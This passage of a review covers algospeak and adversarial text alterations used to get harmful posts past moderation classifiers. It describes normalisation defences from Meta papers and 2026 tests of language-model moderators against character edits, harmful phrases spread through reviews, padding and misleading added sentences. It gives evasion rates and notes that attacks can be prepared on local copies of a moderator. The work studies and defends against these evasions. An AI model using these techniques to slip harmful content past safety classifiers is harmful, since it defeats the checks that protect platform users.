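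These are reports by users. The questionnaire listed very few views as a possible sign of suppression, but a video can also get few views because it interests few people. The survey responses also can't show whether a removed video had broken a rule. Many respondents whose videos had been removed said some people might find that kind of content offensive.

Nonbinary respondents agreed more strongly than men that TikTok's software censors posts about social justice, although the two groups did not differ significantly in reporting that such posts had been removed or suppressed. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a University of Illinois interview with a researcher, similarly reports that users of all backgrounds censored their own language, but members of marginalised groups expressed the most fear.

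That fear may be well founded. Ungless and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Haimson and colleagues in which Black and transgender users of several platforms reported losing posts that followed the rules and described their own experiences. Conservative users also reported many removals, but the removed posts had typically violated policies on hate speech or misinformation. According to the University of Illinois interview, TikTok publishes no statistics showing which communities lose the most posts, so outsiders cannot compare these accounts with TikTok's decisions.

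Disguising words may also fail to prevent some wrongful removals, because a hostile user who understands "le$bean" can report the post as easily as one that says "lesbian". When Ungless and colleagues asked why TikTok removes posts that follow its guidelines, respondents agreed most with the explanation that other users had reported the posts.

Some people alter harmless words because they expect a classifier to flag them by mistake, which also complicates the defences. A platform that treats every altered spelling as suspicious will penalise these people. Normalisation avoids this by restoring the original word before classification, but it exposes them to any error the altered spelling was meant to prevent. For example, if a classifier wrongly treats "lesbian" as sexual content, converting "le$bean" back to "lesbian" brings back the false alarm. Normalisation is therefore fair to these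 users only if the classifier judges the plain word correctly.

### Whether the disguise works

Interviews and surveys can't show whether algospeak gets a video past TikTok's software. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) approaches the question with an experiment in which seven large language models assessed 700 English examples of disguised COVID-19 misinformation. The examples cover seven kinds of algospeak at five levels of disguise. As the disguise grew stronger, the models detected fewer examples, but the terms also became harder to understand. Part of the pattern fit S-shaped curves, in which performance changes little at first, then drops quickly and levels off.

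This trade-off limits what a speaker can gain. With invented figures, and assuming that detection and understanding are independent, the share of readers who both receive a message and understand it might look like this:

| Disguise | Chance of passing the classifier | Readers who understand it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Light | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 40% |
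| Heavy | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Extreme | 95% | 10% | 10% |

A medium disguise works best here, but heavier disguise can work better if speakers teach their audience the code, as established communities do. The experiment could not measure this because it used language models as both the moderator and the readers. Community members may understand terms that a model can't interpret, while newcomers may not understand terms that were in the model's training data. The study also did not use a live platform.

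A disguised post staying up on TikTok proves little about whether the disguise worked unless it is compared with undisguised posts. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) traced far-right videos that used popular sounds and found that very few disappeared, even when the hatred in the audio or text was explicit. The study suggests that TikTok's reliance on user reports may explain this. If, for example, 95 of 100 openly hateful videos stay up and 96 of 100 disguised ones do, the disguise accounts for at most one of those 96.

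To test directly how much algospeak protects its users, researchers would need to post many pairs of similar videos from comparable accounts, choose at random which video in each pair contains the altered word, and compare removals and views. They could avoid publishing abuse by using lawful subjects such as sex education or drug policy, where creators already say that plain words get them into trouble. None of the interview studies, the survey or the language-model experiment made this comparison, so they don't show how large the protection is.

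## What Meta's engineers found in altered posts and how they reversed it

Outside researchers can collect altered spellings but seldom learn how a platform's own engineers deal with them. Two 2022 papers by researchers at Meta and two universities give a partial view, and both rely mainly on normalisation.

### Ten alterations in posts that ask for likes

*Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) studies engagement bait, meaning posts that beg readers to like, comment or share. Facebook shows such posts to fewer people, so people who write them have a reason to disguise the request. The paper lists ten types of alteration, some from earlier research and some from disguised public posts on Facebook, and illustrates them with versions of "Please like and share".

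| Alteration | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol between all letters | P.l.e.a.s.e | Alternating-character rule |
| Space between all letters | l i k e | Alternating-character rule |
| Invisible character between all letters | looks unchanged | Alternating-character rule |
| Look-alike characters | lîke | Character mapping |
| Several characters that together resemble a letter | /\ND | Character mapping |
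| Stray punctuation | Pleas.e | Spelling-based embeddings |
| Stray spaces | lik e | Spelling-based embeddings |
| Neighbouring key | lime | Spelling-based embeddings |
| Swapped letters | sahre | Spelling-based embeddings |
| Vowels repeated or dropped | likee | Spelling-based embeddings |

Bhalerao and colleagues do not say which types of alteration they found on Facebook or how many posts contained them. They do mention that spammers misspell words and that clickbait titles often use look-alike characters.

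### Two rules for unusual characters

The alternating-character rule first joins single characters separated by spaces, so "l i k e" becomes "like". It then checks each word for a symbol that makes up about half of its characters, usually because it fills every second position. Deleting that symbol turns "P.l.e.a.s.e" back into "Please". The symbol must appear at least twice, so the rule leaves "Pleas.e" alone. If a user spaces out two words in a row with no wider gap between them, the rule joins them into one.

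Look-alike characters need a different method. Computers store each character as a number defined by the Unicode standard, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers although they look the same. *Data interference* (2025) calls such characters homoglyphs and describes their use on social media as widespread. A classifier that has learned "hate" in Latin letters will not automatically treat a version with the Cyrillic letter as the same word. The mapping replaces each look-alike with the ordinary letter, using a public table from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard. Bhalerao and colleagues added 38 combinations of their own, such as "/\" for "A".

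### Embeddings based on spelling distance

No fixed table can reverse every typo. For these, the researchers changed the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word in a neural network. Ordinary word embeddings depend on the company a word keeps, so a misspelling that never occurred in training has no embedding at all. The new method starts from spelling. It compares each word with a fixed set of reference words, about 385 in the experiments, using this formula:

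similarity(a, b) = length of the shorter word / edit distance(a, b)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one word into the other. If the words are identical, the edit distance is zero and the similarity is twice the word's length.

Suppose there are only two reference words, "shore" and "like". "Share" is one edit from "shore" and four from "like", so its similarities to them are 5 and 1, respectively. The misspelling "sahre" has similarities of 2.5 and 1, while "like" has 1 and 8. "Sahre" is therefore closer to "share" than to "like". A small neural network then converts these similarities into embeddings, learning from neighbouring words in 40,000 Facebook posts so that the embeddings reflect meaning as well as spelling.

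The method also places unrelated words close together. "Lime" may be a typo for "like" or mean the fruit, and Bhalerao and colleagues found 26 words in a dictionary that are one letter away from "like". Stray spaces cause a different problem, because the program treats "lik e" as two words and averages their embeddings. For dictionary words, that average was about as far from the original word's embedding as a random word's would be.

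### How much the rules recovered

The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on 5,000 labelled Facebook posts and tested it on another 5,000. They used AUC to measure how well it ranked engagement bait above ordinary posts. For the altered test, a program changed every word of three or more letters, choosing at random among the ten types of change. The methods they compared included BERT and FastText, an older method that builds embeddings from character n-grams.

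| Embeddings or model | No rules: unaltered | No rules: altered | With both rules: unaltered | With both rules: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling-based | not reported | not reported | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| FastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| FastText, 10,000 posts, half of them altered | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.787 | 0.750 |

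The abstract compares the first row with undefended FastText. When posts were altered, AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.67 with the researchers' full pipeline and from 0.76 to 0.64 with undefended FastText (0.63 in the table of results). But undefended FastText was better on unaltered text, and it did not have the two rules. With the rules, FastText reached 0.72 on altered posts, which is higher than the spelling-based embeddings scored on unaltered ones. Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledge that FastText performed best overall.

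The simple rules therefore accounted for most of the improvement. For FastText trained on 10,000 posts, they cut the loss from 0.155 to 0.041, even though they target only five of the ten alterations. Adversarial training without the rules raised the result on altered posts by only 0.014. However, this is a weak test of retraining, because apparently only the embeddings, not the classifier itself, were trained on altered posts.

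The experiment used real Facebook posts but not Facebook's real classifier. Bhalerao and colleagues expect production systems to also use evidence such as images, user features and how people engage with a post. They don't say whether Facebook adopted the rules.

### The Adversarial Text Normalizer, step by step

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a separate program, based on the same idea, that can run before any text classifier. It handles inserted characters, replaced characters and masked offensive words.

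| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| As posted | T.h.i.s wàit will k!ll me |
| Inserted characters removed | This wàit will k!ll me |
| Look-alikes replaced | This wait will k!ll me |
| Masked words restored | This wait will kill me |

To remove inserted characters, the program splits the text at its spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring any at the beginning or end. It leaves a word alone if the count is below a threshold or the word looks like a web address. If the threshold is two, "T.h.i.s" has enough marks to be changed, so the program turns its three dots into spaces and then joins the single letters. "K!ll" has only one mark, so it stays unchanged at this stage.

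The program then uses a list of known pairs to replace look-alike characters. To find masked words, it searches for the first and last letters of each term on a list of offensive terms, with the right number of letters or punctuation marks between them. Both "K!ll" and "k**l" match "kill". Bitton and colleagues also give "k\*\*\*" as an example, but the rule they describe would miss it because the last letter is hidden. They compiled the list of offensive terms from those that users commonly masked in flagged content, which is one of the few details in either paper that comes from moderation on a real platform.

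### Which alterations the normaliser reversed

Bitton and colleagues tested the normaliser with five hate-speech models based on RoBERTa. The models had already had adversarial training on texts that people wrote to fool earlier versions. One test used *HateCheck*, and the other used 4,120 texts from the project that produced the models. A program altered the texts at random.

The largest gain, 48.89 points, came from removing invisible characters from *HateCheck* cases, which raised one model's score from 0.58 to 49.47. No *HateCheck* score in the paper exceeds 50, even on unaltered text. The likely reason is that the researchers used only the suite's 2,563 hateful cases and averaged F1 over two classes. With no harmless cases, F1 for the harmless class is zero, so a model that detects a share r of the hateful cases scores

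score = r / (1 + r)

On this reading, the model's detection rate rose from 0.6% to 98%. The table shows the *HateCheck* scores converted in this way and averaged over the five models. For the other test, it shows the average of the published scores, without conversion.

| Alteration | *HateCheck*, detected: altered | After normalisation | Other test, score: altered | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
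| None | 88% | 88% | 74 | 74 |
| Invisible characters | 16% | 88% | 47 | 74 |
| Decorative fonts | 34% | 87% | 50 | 74 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 61% | 88% | 55 | 74 |
| Punctuation inserted | 36% | 65% | 48 | 58 |
| Spaces inserted | 22% | 52% | 48 | 52 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 83% | 83% | 54 | 54 |
| Typos | 75% | 74% | 60 | 60 |
| Words split | 79% | 78% | 57 | 58 |
| Words merged | 88% | 88% | 72 | 72 |

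Invisible characters do so much damage because they break a word into unfamiliar tokens without changing what a reader sees. Whether this works depends on the tokeniser. Bitton and colleagues also tested five models that judge whether evidence supports a statement. Invisible characters reduced four to roughly the level of guessing, but BERT's scores did not change, because its standard tokeniser deletes such characters.

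A large gain from normalisation can therefore mean that nobody had cleaned the text before. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) makes this point about programs that detect AI-written text. Removing invisible characters, replacing 47 look-alikes and applying a standard Unicode conversion exactly restored 97% of the texts that contained invisible characters. One detector wrongly classed 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written when they contained invisible characters, but only 1% after cleaning.

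The normaliser's failure to convert digits and symbols is a more serious gap, as it leaves "Th!s is @ugmented tex7" unchanged. This hardly matters in *HateCheck*, where the models still detect 83% of the cases, but in the other test their average score falls from 74 to 54. The most likely explanation is false alarms, because the other test includes harmless texts. A model that treats odd spelling as a sign of hate would wrongly flag many of those while still catching most hateful cases. This remains a guess, since the two collections also differ in other ways.

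### Merged words and the security specialists

The normaliser also leaves merged words alone, so "Thisis augmented text" comes out unchanged. A program can spot a stray dot easily, but it needs to know the language to decide where a missing space belongs. Even then, "nowhere" could be "now here". Bitton and colleagues ruled out anything that requires knowledge of words because it would take too much computing power.

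The omission made little difference in their tests. Merging words left the average detection rate on *HateCheck* at 88% and lowered the five models' scores in the other test by between one and four points. However, the program merged only some of the words, whereas the Aalto researchers had removed every space. These results don't show how well RoBERTa models would classify text with no spaces.

Attacks by people were harder to reverse. Members of a cybersecurity team wrote 98 hateful texts, at first using tricks they knew from the internet and later with access to the normaliser's code. Normalisation raised the models' average score only from 39.52% to 41.32%. Converted as before, the scores mean that the models detected an average of 64.6 texts without the normaliser and 69.4 with it, so they detected about five more of the roughly 33 that had got through. Each of the ten scores behind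 these averages converts to a whole number of texts out of 98, which supports this reading of the figures.

Many of the 98 texts contained typos or digits in place of letters, which the normaliser does not cover. Others repeated letters or replaced words with emojis. The researchers did not report results for the unaltered texts, so some of the misses may have been unrelated to the alterations. They also combined the results from both halves of the exercise, so readers can't tell how much the attackers gained from seeing the code. Bitton and colleagues conclude that the normaliser offers sufficient protection even against attackers who adapt to it, but five extra texts in 98 are weak evidence for that.

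The results also do not show what happens on Facebook or Instagram, because Bitton and colleagues tested publicly available research models. They do not say whether Meta runs the normaliser on its platforms. They write that simple character changes make up a large proportion of practical threats to classifiers in use, but they publish no counts.

### Normalising or retraining

When a new trick appears, an engineer can write and deploy one function to reverse it without changing the classifier. Retraining requires new labelled examples, computing time and another deployment. But a normaliser adds processing for every post, whereas retraining doesn't slow the classifier. Bitton and colleagues' program handled about 77 texts a second on one server. At that rate, Perspective's peak load of 500 million requests a day would need about 75 such servers.

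A normaliser can reverse only the tricks its developers have described. Eger and Benz found that retraining can also improve a model's performance on tricks it hasn't seen. Bitton and colleagues recommend normalisation for character changes and retraining for changes in wording.

A developer who combines them has to decide whether to normalise the training data too. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on another detector of AI-written text, reports that doing so removed the altered examples the model could have learned from. The final version is trained on raw text and normalises only the text it later has to classify. This works if the normaliser barely changes ordinary text. The Aalto researchers' remedy of removing all spaces changes every text, so the training data must have its spaces removed too.

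Newer normalisers also turn digits back into letters. The one in *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, does this as well as repairing spacing, shortening repeated letters and replacing look-alike characters. Six kinds of alteration lowered the classifier's average F1 score by 9 percentage points, and the normaliser recovered 6.9 of those points. Its developers caution that the normaliser reverses alterations they had applied themselves, so this result has the same weakness as earlier tests of defences.

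### What normalisation can damage

Both fixes did very little damage on unaltered English text. The two rules left the AUC for Facebook posts almost unchanged, and Bitton and colleagues' normaliser changed no hate-speech model's score by more than 0.25 points. The models that judge evidence lost at most 0.6 points. But both teams worked only with English, where accents and other alphabets are rare.

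In Spanish, removing accents turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), so a New Year's greeting could end up containing a vulgar word. It also misspells names such as Núñez. Mapping Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". A normaliser could avoid most of these errors by replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets, but an attacker could get around this by writing an entire word in look-alikes.

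The Unicode table is meant for detecting suspicious characters, not for rewriting text. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, quotes the standard's warning that its mappings "should definitely not be used as a normalization of identifiers", such as usernames. Detection alone would also suit some posts, since a platform could send a word with mixed alphabets for review without deciding which word the user meant.

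Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. The one that Bhalerao and colleagues inserted between letters is part of standard Persian spelling, where it keeps two letters of the same word from joining. Another holds together emojis made of several parts. Deleting it from the rainbow flag leaves a white flag followed by a rainbow, and a classifier may then no longer recognise a reference to gay and transgender people. Bhalerao and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping all emojis before computing embeddings, but that also discards any insult an emoji conveys.

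Rules that undo added spaces and digit substitutions can also wrongly change ordinary English. The initials in "J R R Tolkien" look much like a word with spaces between its letters, and a program that reads every 7 as a "t" would garble dates and prices. *Baszta*'s normaliser therefore leaves numbers, email addresses and links unchanged.

A platform can limit the harm by showing readers the original post and normalising only a copy for the classifier, though the classifier still receives the damaged text. This approach follows guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium. The software documentation *basic-text 0.19.2* sums up that guidance with the warning that normalisation can remove distinctions users made on purpose.

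In *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026), standardising ordinary informal spelling rarely changed the verdict of OpenAI's moderation model. The paper ran 18,373 user-written sentences through the model, once as written and once in standard spelling, and the verdict changed for 385 of them (2.1%). The share flagged rose from 7.02% to 7.63%, with about 250 sentences gaining a flag and 140 losing one. These counts don't show which verdicts were right.

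Normalisation can harm people even when it is correct. Bhalerao and colleagues note that some groups may disguise their words to avoid surveillance or losing their accounts, and they urge anyone who adopts the method to examine its ethics first.

### What Meta has said since 2025

Meta's most specific recent statement about altered spelling concerns search. *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) announced that Instagram would block more search terms for teenagers, and that Meta was "working to make sure" the block would also cover misspellings. Six months later, *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) repeated this in the same words, with the work still in progress.

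Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) had already documented the problem by then. Its testers searched Instagram from teenagers' accounts and found that slightly misspelled queries about self-harm and eating disorders led to harmful content. In one case, Meta's AI assistant correctly identified the topic of the misspelled search on the same screen. Meta therefore had a model that could interpret the typo, but the search filter did not benefit from it. Fairplay, which campaigns for children's safety online, tested only a small number of accounts and makes no claim about how often teenagers see such results. It also tested a search filter, not the classifiers that judge posts.

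Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderating posts, wherever they consistently outperform its current methods. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), these systems are built on large language models. Meta says they can follow changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. It does not mention altered spelling, and its published test results do not report disguised posts separately from plain ones.

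Meta has described one technical defence against altered spacing, a revised tokeniser in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. This small model screens instructions to AI systems for attempts at manipulation. Meta has not said whether its moderation classifiers have a similar defence.

Meta relies less on text to detect organised groups. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes detection based on behaviour and technical traces, which is supposed to work however convincing the content is. Meta acted against one network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated engagement bait to find victims for gift-card fraud. Changing the spelling of "Please like and share" would not have hidden the links between those accounts.

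## Language-model moderators tested in 2026

Meta does not report how its new systems handle disguised posts, but outside researchers can test altered texts on commercial moderation services and on models that anyone can download. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues reported tests of thirteen such systems. The systems included general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; language models fine-tuned for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma; and commercial services, such as Perspective and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

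### How much small edits added

The team first ran three older attack programs on 249 short harmful texts. DeepWordBug and TextBugger make small character changes. TextFooler normally replaces words with synonyms, but a label in the results suggests that this version used look-alike characters. After DeepWordBug's edits, the evasion rate ranged from 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 62.3% for ShieldGemma 2B.

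These rates include texts that a system had already missed before the edits. Yang and colleagues report detection rates on unaltered texts for ten of the thirteen systems, broken down into hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults. The percentages imply 400 category labels for 249 texts, so many texts must belong to more than one category, and the total number missed can only be given as a range. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, missed 11 insults, two violent texts and one sexual text. It missed 11 texts in total (4.4%) if those last three were also among the missed insults, or 14 (5.6%) if there was no overlap. After DeepWordBug's edits, it missed 13.

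| System | Unaltered texts missed (possible range) | Texts missed after DeepWordBug's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.4–5.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0–9.2% | 9.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 12.0–17.7% | 17.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 12.4–18.9% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.7–19.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.1–23.3% | 22.5% |
| Enkrypt AI | 19.3–40.2% | 25.7% |
| Perspective | 21.3–45.0% | 32.4% |
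| Azure AI Content Safety | 21.7–37.3% | 32.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30.5–73.5% | 38.2% |

If both sets of results come from the same 249 texts, DeepWordBug may have caused no additional misses for nine of the ten systems. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception, by one text. The edits raised the share of missed texts by at most about 11 percentage points, for Perspective and Azure. Look-alike characters were slightly more effective. Five systems missed more of the texts with these characters than their earlier misses can explain, though never by more than five texts.

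The three programs' similar results also suggest that the edits had little effect. For any one system, the evasion rates differ by no more than four points. If the edits caused most of the misses, the rates would probably differ more, because the programs change texts in different ways. The similarity makes sense if all three rates mainly reflect the same texts, which the system had already missed before they were edited. ShieldGemma 2B, which is not in the table above, has nearly identical rates of 62.3%, 62.3% and 62.6%, so these probably also consist largely of such texts.

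### A much higher rate for the same program

DeepWordBug did far better in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors and included a September 2024 version of OpenAI's omni-moderation model. The study started with 120 hateful texts that this model and two other detectors had all flagged. DeepWordBug's edits got 67% of them past the OpenAI model. On the earlier study's sample, which contained more borderline texts, the rate was 71%.

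Yang and colleagues found an evasion rate of 18.5% when they used the same program against OpenAI's current version of the model. The choice of texts may explain much of the difference. Their texts had at most ten words, while those in the other study were written by language models and typically had several dozen. A longer text gives the program more words to alter. The two teams may also have used different thresholds, and neither study separates the effects of texts and thresholds.

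Most attacks in the study by Becker and colleagues needed more than 100 queries per text. Attackers can instead practise on their own models, as in the 2019 attack on Perspective. The researchers trained local models that agreed with OpenAI's on about 92% of texts. Attacks prepared on these copies also worked on OpenAI's model, though in most tests less often than on its predecessor. The researchers checked about ten altered texts per attack by hand and judged 80% of DeepWordBug's successes to be as hateful as before. If that share holds for the rest of its successes, about half of the 120 texts got past the moderator and stayed equally hateful. Small edits can therefore still defeat a commercial moderator when a program searches for the right ones. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) goes further by rewriting texts repeatedly.

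### Phrases spread through harmless text

Yang and colleagues' main attack spreads the correctly spelled words of a harmful phrase through a friendly customer review and uses visual emphasis to make them stand out. Readers notice the emphasised words and connect them, but a moderator that processes the text from beginning to end receives a review with some odd words in it.

In the format that readers recognised most often, 92% identified the harmful phrase. None of the ten systems in the table above detected more than 17% of these texts in any category. Azure detected between 12% and 17%, depending on the category, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite between 7% and 12%. The other eight never exceeded 6%. The paper describes this as evasion of "up to" 83.33%, but that is the lowest rate in its results.

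Language models had no clear advantage over older classifiers once the phrases were spread through reviews. Four older classifiers based on BERT or RoBERTa detected 60% to 69% of the unaltered texts, far fewer than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but they still detected 15% to 20% of the altered ones.

Mixing the phrases into harmless text without emphasis gave an evasion rate of about 70% against Perspective. By the calculation above, Perspective had missed 21% to 45% of the unaltered texts, so mixing probably added at least 25 percentage points. With emphasis, the evasion rate rose to 99%. Perspective cannot detect highlighting in plain text, so this rise presumably came from formatting codes or a different arrangement of the words.

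The result resembles what happened when the Aalto researchers added harmless words to hateful tweets, but the cause may differ, because they kept the hateful message intact and this attack separates its words. Harmless words could offset harmful ones in the score, or they could stop the model from connecting the parts of the phrase. In tests of the full attack, evasion of Perspective and Azure stayed above 90% even when the proportion of harmless text changed greatly, which suggests that separating the words matters more than the amount of text around them. To test this, researchers would need to compare an intact phrase with a separated one in the same review.

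The experiment is a limited guide to what would happen on a platform. The harmful texts come from AdvBench, a collection made for testing attacks on language models, and the surrounding text comes from reviews with top ratings. Real abuse is often longer and depends on who is talking to whom. The researchers also queried the moderation systems directly, so account histories and user reports played no part.

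In the second round of the reader study, the average recognition rate across all 21 formats was 80%. The 250 participants knew that the study involved harmful language, looked for it on their phones, and typed what they found. In separate surveys with only harmless texts, participants reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so the high recognition rate was not just a result of people saying yes to everything. Someone scrolling through reviews might not notice a harmful phrase, so Yang and colleagues describe their figures as applying to informed and attentive readers.

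The researchers tested a range of thresholds for Perspective and Azure on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and even the best threshold had limited effect on the attack. Thresholds low enough to catch more of the hidden phrases made the classifiers considerably less accurate overall.

### Models released in 2026

Most of the models in that comparison are at least a year old. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in October, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and three models from the GLM series. They also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. The test used 100 harmful requests to an AI assistant, not social media posts.

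Li and colleagues surrounded each request with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. No system let through more than 5% of the requests it had originally blocked. In the Aalto experiments, by contrast, adding 50 or fewer harmless words made several classifiers miss most hateful texts. The new models probably resist padding better, at least when the harmful part stays in one piece. However, Li and colleagues call their result inconclusive because their planned comparison of borderline and clear-cut requests did not work.

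A success rate of 5% may also reflect chance. When the researchers resent the same requests unchanged, the five language models made a different decision in 4.8% to 8.6% of cases. Some of the new decisions were stricter, so not all of these changes would count as successful attacks. Small differences still need a control, however. If a moderator misses two more texts out of 249 after an edit, resending the originals might have produced the same change.

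Character changes rarely fooled Jev. Replacing letters with digits got 9% of its blocked requests through, and look-alike characters got none through. *JevAdvBench* (2026) likewise found that traditional small edits barely affected Jev's decisions. Jev resisted these changes partly because it was strict. It wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the language models. The harmless requests deliberately resembled harmful ones, so these rates would be lower for everyday posts.

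Added text still fooled some models when it made a false claim about the message. In a separate test, Li and colleagues added one sentence to each phishing email that misdescribed the email's purpose. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the emails it had previously flagged. The five general-purpose language models missed up to 28%, and Jev missed none. Words like "love" fooled older classifiers because they were common in harmless text. A language model can ignore such words and still give weight to a false explanation, because it has to use context to distinguish, for example, a threat from a news report about one.

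Some developers now train moderators specifically to handle altered text. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes one such model and a test in which a program keeps finding new ways to rewrite harmful posts to get them past the model. The test counts an attack as successful only if the rewritten post gets through and keeps its harmful meaning.

### What attention heads reveal

Researchers can also study these failures by looking inside the model. In BERT and similar models, attention heads control how much the model draws on other words when it processes a given word. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, switched off the heads one at a time to find which ones contributed to errors. BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's moderation model, has 1,024.

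The attack replaced words, using full access to the model to choose the replacements. In one example, changing "your observations" to "your terms" made a classifier pass a comment that still compared its target to "most imbeciles". The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of all texts, depending on the model and dataset. The abstract's claim that such attacks can reduce accuracy to almost zero applies only to the altered texts that fooled the model.

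For RoBERTa trained on user comments, switching off a single head restored the correct verdict for about 70% of the texts that had fooled it. This result does not support using the method against evasion, because most of those texts were harmless comments that the altered wording had made look toxic. The attack succeeded on 2,415 of the 7,400 comments in the test, but only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the successes (76%) were false alarms. Switching off a head that responds to toxicity corrects many of these false alarms, but it also makes real toxicity harder to detect.

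Another of the paper's tests shows how large that cost is. If t is the share of toxic comments in a test set, the overall loss of accuracy on unaltered text is

loss = t × (drop in toxic comments detected) − (1 − t) × (drop in false alarms)

With RoBERTa's two most vulnerable attention heads switched off, accuracy fell by 1.67 percentage points when 10% of comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. It follows from these two figures that the share of toxic comments detected fell by about 41 points and the false-alarm rate by about 3. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report an accuracy loss of at most 0.6 points for the comments because nearly all comments in that test were harmless. On a platform, switching off these heads would help people who want to post abuse.

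Retraining looks better where toxic texts made up a larger share of the successful attacks. On machine-written statements about minorities, about 45% of the altered texts that fooled RoBERTa were toxic. Switching off two heads corrected the verdict on 30% of a test sample, while retraining on altered examples corrected it on 59% without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. However, as in many of the earlier retraining tests, the model was tested on the same kind of attack it was retrained on.

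In Llama Guard 2, the attention heads that mattered most for ordinary decisions were in the middle layers, while most of the vulnerable ones were in the first two. Switching off one of those early heads corrected the verdict on 37% of the texts that had fooled the model. The two groups did not overlap, so switching off vulnerable heads might do less damage than in RoBERTa, but the researchers did not measure the effect on unaltered text.

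### Scoring several versions of a post

A platform can also avoid relying on the exact wording of a post. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model first writes several new versions of a post with the same meaning. Several classifiers then score the original and all the new versions, and the system combines the results:

score = Σ w(i, j) × p(i, j)

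Here p(i, j) is the score that classifier j gives to version i, and w(i, j) is its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Suppose an altered insult scores 0.2, but four rewritten versions score 0.8 each. With equal weights the combined score is 0.68, so a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the post. The attacker chose an alteration that fools a classifier in one particular wording, and rewriting the post removes that alteration.

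The full system first gives more weight to versions on which the classifiers agree and to classifiers whose scores change little between versions. A classifier can be consistently wrong, so a neural network then adjusts these weights using training data. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack for hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

The method assumes that the classifiers would have caught the original message and that the rewritten versions keep its harmful meaning. The first assumption fails for the many plain texts that ShieldGemma 9B missed. The second can fail because language models often avoid repeating abuse. Becker and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase hateful texts as an attack on Perspective. Of ten results they checked by hand, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group. If a defence used such a model, it could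 turn an insult into polite criticism, and the low scores for those versions would bring down the average.

A phrase spread through a review causes a further problem, because the rewriting model receives the same sequence of words as the moderator and may drop the odd ones as mistakes. The method also takes considerable computation. Three classifiers must each score the original post and its four new versions, which makes 15 scores per post in addition to the rewriting.

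### Judging an image of the post

A platform could show a moderator what readers see by rendering each post as an image and passing it to a model that processes both images and text. The image would show highlighting and the position of words. Invisible characters would disappear, and a Cyrillic "а" would look like a Latin one.

*See the Text* (2025) supports part of this idea. Its method turns text into an image before a language model processes it. When the researchers altered letters or words, the model's internal representation changed less than it did with ordinary tokens. But the study did not test moderation, and reading from images initially made the models answer questions less accurately. One model's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 53.5%, then rose to 59.7% after further training. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 27.1% and recovered only to 35.2%.

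Models that process images can also miss words that people see in ASCII art, where users arrange ordinary characters to draw a large word. A model may recognise the small characters but not the word. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) describes this as a known weakness and tests how image resolution affects detection by eight models. Shrinking the image may help a model recognise the overall shape, but it also makes normal text harder to read. A platform might therefore have to check a post at more than one size.

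It would also have to decide which image to check, because a post's lines can break in different places on a phone and on a computer. Running a large model on every post is expensive even without images. The language models that Li and colleagues tested took about 4 to 24 seconds per text. At four seconds each, the 500 million requests a day that Perspective handled at its peak would require about 23,000 simultaneous checks.

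A cheaper option is to render only posts with unusual formatting or characters as images and let a text classifier handle the rest. Attackers could look for formatting that people notice but the selection rule does not detect. The platform could estimate how often they succeed by checking a random sample of the remaining posts as images.

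## Posts that escaped moderation on Chinese platforms

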